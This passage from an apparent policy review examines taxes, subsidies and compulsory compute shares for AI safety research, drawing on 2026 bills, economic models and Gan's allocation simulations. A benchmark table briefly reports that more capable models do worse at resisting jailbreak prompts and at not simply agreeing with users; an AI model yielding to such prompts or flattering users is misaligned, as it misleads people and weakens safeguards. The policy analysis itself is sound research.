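If the developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, it multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so reducing both amounts proportionally makes the developer safer. It gains more safety from lower performance than it loses from doing less safety work. When θ is less than α/β, the same reduction makes it less safe.

The table assumes that α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and that the developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, a 10% risk.

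| θ | Doubling all compute multiplies s by | Halving it multiplies s by | Risk after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 7.3% |

This algebra leaves out the race, in which a higher price of compute might also change how developers divide their compute between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues' numerical results for the full model include that response. In those results, a higher price made a safe outcome more likely for identical developers if and only if θ exceeded α/β.

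The ambiguity disappears if the tax applies only to compute for performance and developers keep the same amount for safety. With θ at 0.5, halving Xp alone multiplies s by 1.19, which lowers the risk to 8.5%. But such a tax would encourage developers to relabel performance work as safety work, as a tax credit for safety research would.

There is very little evidence about θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers, which found that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. This is better evidence about α and β than about θ. The researchers also measured model size instead of compute, and how a chatbot answers harmful requests may be weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Jensen and colleagues add that θ could be low or negative for products such as self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are safe.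 θ could be high for systems that become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

If θ is low, a tax on all compute could do harm. But the model doesn't account for time, and one of the main arguments for slowing down is that it would give safety researchers longer to work before dangerous systems arrive. A compute tax could be worthwhile for that reason even where the table shows a higher risk.

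### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A regulator that has chosen a good tax base must still set the rate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator and a developer who disagree about how dangerous a system is. The developer is more optimistic, but the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. In the first period, the developer releases the system to everyone or tests it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal any harm but exposes more people to it. In the second period, the developer releases the system fully or withdraws it.

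A regulator could tax the developer afterward for whatever harm occurred. If they had the same beliefs, this would work, because the developer would weigh the harm to others exactly as the regulator does. But suppose a system is worth $60 million, the regulator expects it to do $100 million of harm, and the developer expects only $30 million. The developer expects a $30 million tax bill and releases the system. If the regulator is right, society loses $40 million on average.

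The regulator can instead charge developers in advance for the harm it expects. This works better because a developer's optimism no longer lowers the charge. In the second period, the regulator can set the tax at zero for systems it considers beneficial and at the full sale price for those it considers harmful, and every developer will respond correctly.

The advance tax fails in the first period, when the developer chooses the size of the test. An optimistic developer wants a larger test than a cautious one, so the right tax depends on what the developer believes. If the regulator asks about those beliefs, the developer can lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A single rate for all developers leads the most optimistic to test on too many people and the most cautious to test on too few.

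Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limits instead of taxes. The regulator caps how many users a developer can test on, then approves full release or orders withdrawal depending on the result. No developer in their model is more cautious than the regulator, so each one tests on exactly as many users as the cap allows, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company running such a test voluntarily.

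Requiring approval also works when companies can't pay for the damage they do, as in a catastrophe. In such cases, charging for harm afterward fails even when everyone agrees about the risk.

Taxes on actual harm work well in more ordinary conditions, when developers know much more than regulators, both largely agree about the risk, and courts can trace the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, in which an advance tax achieves the best outcome. Gans's model doesn't include private disagreement about risk.

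The case for approval over taxes depends on strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so how well their policy works depends on how accurate those beliefs are. They also assume that a small test can reveal the danger and that withdrawing a system undoes its release. When a release can't be undone, the best policy in their model is to permit or forbid it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have separately argued for delaying adoption while society learns about the risk of disaster. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues also covers only the release of a finished system, whereas a tax on training acts before anyone has a system to test.

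### Penalties or rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares taxing dangerous work with subsidizing safe work in a simulated race. Teams compete in pairs and copy the strategies of successful teams. Careful teams always take precautions, while reckless teams move faster by never taking them but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

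Suppose recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is much larger than any earnings along the way. Two reckless teams then do better than two careful ones if the risk of disaster is below 33%, because 1.5 times a 67% chance of keeping the prize is about 1. But competition makes recklessness spread whenever the risk is below 78%, so at risks between 33% and 78%, teams end up reckless even though they would all be better off careful.

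In these simulations, other teams, not a government, provide the incentives. A careful team can penalize a reckless rival by slowing it down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. It can reward another careful team by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds that team up. Either way, the team that acts loses some speed.

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, penalties usually reduce recklessness at least as well as rewards. Penalties can work even when they slow both teams equally, whereas a reward has to speed up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more. When the risk is below 33%, strong penalties can prevent fast development that would have left the teams better off. Han and colleagues call this overregulation, and rewards don't cause it. They conclude that rewards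 are safer when nobody knows the level of risk, and that penalties are more effective when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

The model's threshold for overregulation would be far too high for catastrophic AI risk. A 33% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model only because the disaster ruins nobody except the reckless team. If it also cost outsiders ten times the value of the prize, recklessness would benefit society only when the risk was below about 3%. Overregulation would still be possible, but over a much narrower range of risks. Rewards that speed up development would also leave less time for safety research, an effect the model leaves out.

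### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a taxed activity moves to another country or to something the tax doesn't cover. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, expect that taxes on data centers' electricity or water use could lead companies to look for places with the lowest rates, including abroad. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, likewise argues that a compute tax would drive investment abroad.

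Leakage is a bigger problem for a tax meant to reduce catastrophic risk than for most environmental taxes. A data center that moves abroad stops using local water, but a catastrophe that starts there can still harm its former neighbors. Suppose a tax removes 100 training runs from a country and 60 of them take place elsewhere instead. If those 60 are as dangerous as before, the tax achieves only 40% of the risk reduction it appears to. If weaker oversight makes each of them twice as dangerous, they add as much risk as 120 runs at home, and the tax increases total risk.

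Developers can also avoid a tax without moving. A tax on training compute rewards methods that get the same capability from less computing. Gordon and Patel point out that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Developers could also distill smaller models from larger ones, or let a model do more computing each time someone uses it. Some of these changes would lower the tax bill without making the system less dangerous.

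The taxes that are hardest to avoid do the least to slow training. Irwin, Wu and Barez note that a company can shift its profits to a low-tax country by transferring ownership of its software there. A token tax prevents this because it applies where the customer is, regardless of where the model runs. But it misses companies that run a freely available model on their own computers. It also needs a consistent unit, but different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

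A chip tax may be the best compromise for slowing capability research, because chips are physical objects that governments can count. Ramzanali's list includes both a tax on computer equipment and a fee on chip exports. A country that charged both at similar rates would tax the chips its companies sell abroad as well as those its own data centers buy. Foreign chipmakers would still avoid these charges when selling to other countries, and could gain customers there.

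### The taxes proposed in 2026

American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2026, mostly to raise money for people who might lose their jobs or live near data centers.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Main uses of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tokens or revenue from AI services | Public jobs and training |
| Senator Sanders | Half of the stock of large AI companies, once | A public fund that pays dividends |
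| Representative Salinas | Electricity used by data centers | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup and infrastructure |
| Senator Wyden | Data centers, through a new excise tax and smaller tax breaks | Affected communities and workers |
| Senator Warren | AI companies, partly according to energy use | Workers |

The first of these is U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which its sponsors introduced in the House on August 6. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that, while unemployment is 5% or less, a company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise with unemployment. At the 2% and 3% rates, a company with $10 billion of AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion at market prices would pay $300 million, because 2% of the token value is only $240 million. The token value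 determines the tax only if it is more than 1.5 times the revenue, as it might be for a company that gives much of its service away.

All receipts would go to a trust fund for jobs, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Anyone who deploys an open-weight model would also pay if they used it to cut workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This would close part of the gap for companies that run their own models. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it first.

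Sanders's bill comes closest to singling out powerful models. It would apply to AI businesses with more than $200 million in receipts, and its definition of AI services includes models trained with more than a set amount of computing, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that the bill also has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax. But a one-time tax on a company's stock doesn't raise the cost of its next training run. It would discourage new research only if companies expected another one.

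Salinas's tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise a projected $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. It would increase the cost of compute, but by too little to slow AI developers. If an advanced chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the tax adds 0.6% to the rental price.

Ramzanali's paper, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists 34 possible taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies, automation, and business and wealth in general. Its summary gives several purposes for them, including raising revenue, making data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs, and checking the power of large companies. Lowering catastrophic risk and funding safety research are not among them. The think tank Brookings published its own review, *Taxing artificial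 intelligence*, by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, in October 2026. Two months earlier, Patel and Tracy Gordon had warned that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

None of the announced plans for the bills in the table sets aside money for safety research. Faivre and Cen come somewhat closer by recommending that AI taxes pay for government oversight, such as audits and monitoring. They also count catastrophic risk among the harms that might justify a tax. *Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025), a commentary in The Asset, lists AI safety research among the things an AI tax could fund, as the American gasoline tax pays for highways.

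Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether governments should tax graphics processing units, the main chips used for AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. He doesn't answer, although he thinks leaving AI companies to themselves is almost certainly inefficient. Even a 5% tax on the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would raise $2.5 billion if its spending stayed the same, which is more than all the charitable funding expected for AI safety that year. A tax that low would do little to slow capability research, but it wouldn't need to if it paid for good safety research. It would also make developers' own safety experiments more expensive, unless the government exempted them and hired auditors to check which experiments qualified.

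## Using taxes and subsidies together to steer research

A tax on capability research discourages work that endangers other people, but it doesn't pay anyone to produce safety knowledge that other people use. Suppose a developer is considering two projects. The capability project would earn it $100 million and do $130 million of expected harm to others. The safety project would cost $40 million, save the developer $20 million in accidents, and be worth another $200 million to everyone else. If the government taxes the capability project by $130 million, the developer cancels it. But no tax on capability research, however high, makes the safety project profitable. A $25 million subsidy does, but without the tax the developer still goes ahead with the capability project. The government needs both instruments for the developer to make the right choice about both projects, which is why economists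 usually want a separate instrument for each market failure.

A tax that slows capability research can also make subsidized safety research more productive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before the next one replaces it.

### The climate model

The best-known argument for combining taxes and subsidies comes from climate economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy in which prices and policy affect what scientists choose to work on. Goods are made from clean and dirty inputs, such as renewable and fossil energy, and each input needs its own machines. In every period, scientists choose whether to try to improve clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds has a monopoly on the improved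 machine for one period, after which anyone can build on it.

The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) · (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) · (Lc/Ld) · (Ac/Ad)

where c stands for clean and d for dirty, η is the chance of success, p the price of the input, L the number of workers producing it, A the average quality of existing machines, and α the share of income that goes to machines. Prices favor the less advanced input, which is scarcer. Market size favors the input with more workers, because they need more machines. Existing quality favors the more advanced input, because a success improves any machine by the same percentage, and that is worth more on a better machine.

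Which forces are stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. If ε is 3, α is one third and the chances of success are equal, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly (Ac/Ad)^(4/3). Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research when dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, and about 16% as much when they are four times as good. Each success in dirty research therefore makes the next dirty project more attractive, and without a policy the economy heads for environmental disaster.

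A temporary subsidy can reverse this. While it lasts, clean machines improve and dirty ones do not. Once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists prefer to work on them even without the subsidy.

The carbon tax, unlike the research subsidy, is meant to cut pollution now. It also makes dirty research less profitable, so a government could rely on the tax alone, but would usually have to set it higher than current pollution justifies. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, the initial tax would have to be 40 times as high without the research subsidy as with it.

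The table shows what different mistakes cost, as a percentage of consumption in every period. The discount rate measures how much less people care about the future with each year they have to wait.

| Mistake | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax but no research subsidy | 1.02% | 1.66% | 1.92% | 3.15% |
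| Starting ten years late | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| Starting 30 years late | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

Delay is costly because dirty technology pulls further ahead, so growth is later slow for longer while clean technology catches up. But the cost is large only at the low discount rate. In the last column, research doesn't move to clean technology for about 50 years even under the best policy, so a ten-year delay hardly matters.

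There is evidence that real companies respond in these ways. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, by Aghion and others, examines car industry patents across 80 countries. Companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies with a history of dirty patents also tended to produce more of them.

### If safety research replaces capability research

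The hopeful result in the climate model depends on clean energy being able to do the same job as dirty energy. Some AI safety research also aims to produce a substitute. LawZero, for example, is trying to build a useful AI system in a different and safer way. If such a system could compete with today's models, a temporary subsidy might be enough to establish it. Starting the subsidy early would also matter, because current methods already attract most of the researchers, chips and customers.

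But an alternative technology may also be harmful. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two rival technologies whose possible harms people discover mainly by using them. Without intervention, too many scientists work on the leading technology, because they look at the average return to research on it and ignore how little one more scientist adds.

Gans finds that it can be better to keep most scientists on the leading technology than to move them to the alternative, even when the leading one is known to be harmful. Suppose each research success adds $10 billion to a technology's value and a harmful technology does $14 billion of damage. The leading technology has had one success and is harmful, so using it loses $4 billion. A second success would make it worth $6 billion. A first success on the alternative would make it worth $10 billion minus its expected harm.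 If the alternative has a 20% chance of being harmful, it would be worth $7.2 billion, and most scientists should work on it. If the chance is 40%, it would be worth $4.4 billion, and most should keep improving the harmful technology.

This argument fails if the harm is greater than any benefit that further research could bring, as in a catastrophe. Gans notes that the case for bans is then stronger. At lower levels of harm, taxes do at least as well as bans in the model, and making companies liable for actual damage does at least as well as taxes.

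Gans also finds a special case in which a tax equal to the expected harm is enough by itself, with no research subsidy. This need not contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, because the tax applies in the last period of Gans's model, when no later researchers remain to build on a discovery. Much of the value of safety research comes from what others later do with it, so the special case is a poor guide to funding it.

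Gans also finds, more usefully for AI, that if a regulator can tax only the technology it knows to be harmful, the tax should be lower than the full harm. A full tax would push too many scientists toward an alternative that may be just as dangerous.

### If safety research makes capable systems less dangerous

Most AI safety research makes capable systems less dangerous, for example by adding filters and monitors, rather than replacing capability research. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case in a variant of their model, where scientists can either make machines more productive or make them pollute less. Subsidies for cleaner machines can prevent disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they slow long-run growth by drawing scientists away from productivity. The best policy still includes both a tax and a subsidy as long as later researchers can build on earlier discoveries.

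For AI, this means a government shouldn't expect to fund safety research for a few years and then leave it to the market. Each new generation of models may need new safeguards, and developers will still gain only part of the benefit from finding them.

In another version of the model, the economy can't produce much without both inputs. If ε is 0.5 and dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, clean research earns about 26% more than dirty research, so scientists switch to clean research on their own. AI developers may likewise turn to safety research when poor safety holds back their products. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may also slow capability research directly, since developers can't make good use of systems they can't control to automate research. In that case, developers would pay for some alignment research without a subsidy, but that research would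 also remove an obstacle to building more powerful systems.

### If safety research speeds up capability research

Training from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that made AI more capable. Researchers developed it partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method helped turn programs that continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. It made models easier to direct, but it also created a very profitable product and gave companies more reason to race.

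Supporters of such research reply that safety methods are useful only if developers adopt them. Training on human feedback, for example, spread quickly because it improved products. This is a good argument for making safety methods cheap and convenient, but a weaker one for subsidizing methods that also increase capabilities, since companies would pay for much of that research anyway. Public money is best spent on methods that are cheap for developers to use but not profitable enough for them to develop.

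Ren and colleagues provide some evidence about which areas of safety improve along with capabilities. On about half of the safety benchmarks they examined, scores closely tracked general ability. The table gives examples from chat models, with every test scored so that a higher score is safer.

| What the test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
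| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Resisting human-written prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models did worse on the last three tests, so general progress was unlikely to solve those problems, and subsidizing work on them looks more worthwhile. But a funder worried about spillovers needs to know how much a safety project speeds up capability research, and these correlations only show how safety scores change as models become more capable.

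*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a combined tax and subsidy that accounts for such spillovers. A broker would help AI companies share data and computing power, charge them a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting speed-up, and spend the money on alignment research. If a share ρ of that research advances capabilities, only 1 − ρ of the money improves safety. With ρ at 30%, a $1 billion fund would put $700 million into safety and $300 million into faster capability progress. If ρ is high enough, each additional deal does more harm than good. Kapelko concludes that the hardest part of starting such a fund would be finding research that doesn't accelerate the race. However, the model takes ρ from the kind of correlation that Ren and colleagues measured, which is not the same as the share of money that speeds up capability research.

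Spillovers can also help. In a model by Gan, a regulator has to divide a developer's compute among safety research, capability research and customers before knowing how well safety research works. The regulator also limits the delay to new capabilities and the loss of service to customers. If safety research speeds up capability research, moving compute to safety causes less delay, so the regulator can move more within these limits.

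Not knowing whether spillovers exist can therefore lead the regulator to a riskier choice. In one version, which assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, that choice could leave the risk as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Learning whether safety research advances capabilities would eliminate that added risk, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

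Some safety research could increase danger even without speeding up capability research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that methods for controlling an AI system's behavior in detail could help malicious users as well as responsible ones. It recommends that papers on alignment include a short assessment of this risk, and a funder could easily require one.

None of these papers from 2025 and 2026 measures how much safety research has accelerated capability research. They offer arguments and models, so the size of the spillover is still unknown.

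### Choosing projects

A funder could compare how much a project directly reduces risk with how much earlier it makes dangerous systems arrive. The following example uses illustrative figures. All three projects cost the same, and each month that dangerous systems arrive earlier adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

| Project | Direct reduction in risk | Dangerous systems arrive sooner by | Risk added by arriving sooner | Net change in risk |
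|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 0.05 points | 0.15 months | 0.075 points | +0.025 points |
| Interpretability | 0.03 points | 0.02 months | 0.01 points | −0.02 points |
| A monitor for harmful actions | 0.01 points | 0 months | 0 points | −0.01 points |

A project lowers risk overall only if it directly reduces risk by more than 0.5 points for each month of acceleration it causes. Human feedback fails this test because its ratio of direct reduction to acceleration is about 0.33. The ratio is useful for rejecting projects, but ranking them by it is misleading. The monitor has the best ratio because it causes no acceleration, but the interpretability project reduces risk twice as much for the same money.

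The right choice also depends on whether the government controls the pace of capability research. If a tax or a rule kept dangerous systems from arriving any sooner, human feedback would become the best of the three projects. A fixed tax rate would not be enough, because a discovery that makes capability research more productive also makes the tax easier to afford. The government would have to raise the rate after such a discovery to keep the pace the same.

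Both sides of the ratio are hard to measure. A funder could require applicants to test the same model with and without their method, using equal computing power and a range of safety and capability tests. This would catch immediate gains in capability, but the results would depend heavily on which tests were chosen. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found that one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20.1%. They also found it hard to predict which safety tests would track capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety is generally harder to measure than capabilities, so a funder who relies on test results may undervalue the safety gain.

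The largest spillovers may also appear years later and in other people's products. Early experiments with human feedback trained simulated robots and game-playing programs. A funder who had tested those systems carefully would have learned very little about what the method would later do for chatbots.

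## Requiring developers to devote computing power to safety

A government could require every frontier developer to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research. Taxes and subsidies, by contrast, change the price of research and leave developers to decide how much to do. Under a requirement, taxpayers would pay only for enforcement. A quarter of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would be $12.5 billion, nearly seven times the charitable funding expected for AI safety that year.

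A minimum also limits crowding out, because a developer can't respond to other people's research by cutting its own below the required amount. In the earlier model of voluntary spending, four developers spend a total of $16 billion, while the best total for society is $69 billion. If the law made each developer spend a quarter of that $69 billion, each would pay about $13.3 billion more. But its expected loss from a catastrophe would fall by about $10 billion, so it would be about $3.3 billion worse off overall. Reaching the same total with a subsidy would cost taxpayers $68.7 billion.

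But the government would have to know how much to require. The correct subsidy rate depends only on how much of society's loss a developer would bear, whereas the correct minimum also depends on how much risk there is and how well research reduces it. If safety research were five times as expensive as in the example, a $69 billion minimum would be far too low.

### From pledges to proposed rules

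The best-known commitment of this kind was voluntary. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, committed the company to devoting 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said the company never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the final year.

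These people were anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The company had said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety share would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to compute the company already had. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of today's compute will be about 2% of the total in two years and 0.25% in four. A legal minimum would therefore have to be a share of current compute, with a stated period and someone outside the company to check it.

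In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. If research uses 55% of a developer's compute and customers use the rest, a third of the research share is only about 18% of the total. That share would also cover work on ethical use as well as safety research.

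The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026. It would require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Developers could instead donate the safety share to safety nonprofits. The main purpose is to slow capability research while letting developers keep earning money. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and would rise once auditors had learned to enforce it.

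The customer minimum has loopholes. A developer could sell access to an outside firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. Or the developer could train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

### A model of the three uses

A developer that has to do more safety research must take the compute from other uses. Gan uses an allocation model to examine whether it should come from customers or from capability research. The model covers the same takeoff period as Gan's race model and starts from the same division of compute: 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Total compute again doubles every six months.

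The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it uses, so returns diminish. Halving its share of compute from 50% to 25% extends the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22. By the same formula, cutting its share to 10% would extend the period to about 28 months. The 10% figure corresponds to the AI Futures Project's proposal, which leaves 5% for capability research and assumes that the published safety work speeds up capabilities as much as another 5% would.

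Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard:

hazard = (danger from using the system + danger from advancing it) · exp(−S)

Each month adds to S in proportion to

½ + ½ · √(s/5%)

where s is the share of compute used for safety. Half of the learning at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying systems already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% produces only about 21% more knowledge a month.

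Customers also get diminishing returns from compute, and they benefit from better models. The regulator minimizes the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might then overtake the developer.

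If only customers give up compute and the shares stay constant, these limits allow a safety share of 14.8%. Customers keep 35.2% of compute instead of 45%. They lose about 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value of their services, because compute has diminishing returns.

### Who should give up the compute

Moving another percentage point of compute to safety directly produces the same safety knowledge whether it comes from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research also slows capability progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but keeps each dangerous system in use for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer use, so a point taken from capability research reduces total hazard by 25% more than a point taken from serving customers.

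But slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they get better models later. They also wait longer for the compute that capability research will free up when the takeoff period ends. Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research prolongs that period by about three days.

How much service customers lose from the delay depends on how much of the freed compute they can use. If they can use all of it, their share will jump to 95%, and they lose a lot of service with each day of delay. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share will be only 45%, and they lose little. The table compares the two cases, starting from the 14.8% safety share. One unit of lost service equals about two and a half weeks of average service during the takeoff period.

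| Customers' share after the takeoff period | Hazard cut per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | Hazard cut per unit of lost service, if capability research does | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customers loses as much value as taking it from capability research when customers would receive 63.5% of compute after the research finishes. If their share would be higher, the compute should come from customers alone. If it would be lower, capability research should give up some as well. At the break-even share, finishing the research raises the value of customers' services by 34%, since √(63.5/35.2) is about 1.34. The increase would be 64% if their share rose to 95%, but only 13% if it rose to 45%.

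The 63.5% figure is sensitive to Gan's other assumptions. If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute at the start, a cut there causes less delay, and capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety regardless of how much customers could use later. According to its accounts, Anthropic devoted at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, to uses other than serving paying customers. Those figures include free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%. Gan nevertheless concludes from the 2026 accounts that compute for safety should come from capability research.

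A larger loss of services for customers has the same effect, because each further percentage point of compute is worth more to them as their share shrinks. Once the permitted loss reaches about 30%, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the freed compute.

The result also depends on how quickly customers' returns diminish. In the baseline, the value of services rises with the square root of their quantity. If it rose with the fourth root, returns would diminish faster, and capability research should always contribute. If it rose with the three-quarters power, returns would diminish more slowly, the threshold would fall to 42.9%, and customers should bear the burden in both cases in the table. Gan cites demand estimates that point toward quickly diminishing returns, though they measure only short-run responses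 to price.

Together, these tests favor taking any large compulsory share from capability research. A modest share could come from the compute that serves customers, if the developer already devotes about half its compute to them and could quickly give them more.

### Why early safety work is worth more

Safety knowledge protects against all the hazard still to come, so a discovery prevents more hazard the earlier it is made. Suppose the total hazard is 0.2 in the first half of the takeoff period and 0.8 in the second. A discovery that cuts later hazard by 10% removes 0.10 if it comes at the start, 0.08 if it comes halfway, and nothing if it comes at the end. Early safety research also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that point.

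The table shows Gan's results for the case in which customers give up the compute used for safety. Each rule reduces their services by the same 11.5%, and none delays capability research.

| Rule | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for the first 30% of capability progress, then 5% | 52.1% |
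| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14%, and if the starting risk is 10%, the rule lowers it to 5.3%. Letting the rule also cut capability research lowers the first result by at most another 0.9 points in the baseline. The gain would be much larger, at 8.5 points, for a developer that started with 65% of its compute in capability research, if customers can't use the freed compute.

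This timing conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to begin with a small safety share and increase it. Gan assumes that the regulator can enforce any share from the first day, while the AI Futures Project expects enforcement to take practice. A government could satisfy both by testing a small share years before the dangerous period, so that it could enforce a high share as soon as that period began.

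Early work might also be less valuable than the model suggests. If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, saving some of the compute for later can make sense. In Gan's model, productivity has to rise more than about 3.2-fold over the takeoff period before waiting can be better than working early. AI systems that automate research might well raise it that much, since Gan already assumes they make capability research ten times as fast.

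### How much depends on the assumptions

Like Gan's race model, this one takes its 75% risk from a single worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, regulation based on risk assessments could lower the risk to about 40%. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

Gan also uses the 40% to set the productivity of safety research, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to that level. The twelve-stage rule would leave a 43% risk if the pause lowered the risk to 30%, and a 58% risk if the pause lowered it only to 50%. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends largely on a figure that nobody has measured.

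The next table shows results under other assumptions. In every row, the rule is a constant safety share of 14.5%, with capability research at 50%. Each row keeps the baseline assumptions except those it changes. A less favorable assumption raises the risk without the rule as well as with it.

| Assumption | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research is half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
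| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Old safety knowledge gradually loses half its value for stronger models | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| Safety research benefits more from the growth in compute | 59.2% | 35.2% |
| Danger continues after the takeoff period at a quarter of its final rate | 95.6% | 84.7% |
| Danger continues at its full final rate | 99.98% | 99.25% |

In the last two rows, the danger then declines as safety research continues. The baseline assumes that it ends altogether, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align later systems. If that assumption is wrong, a temporary safety share achieves much less. But the assumption matters little for the choice between customers and capability research, because the 63.5% threshold rises only to 65.8% when the danger continues at its full rate.

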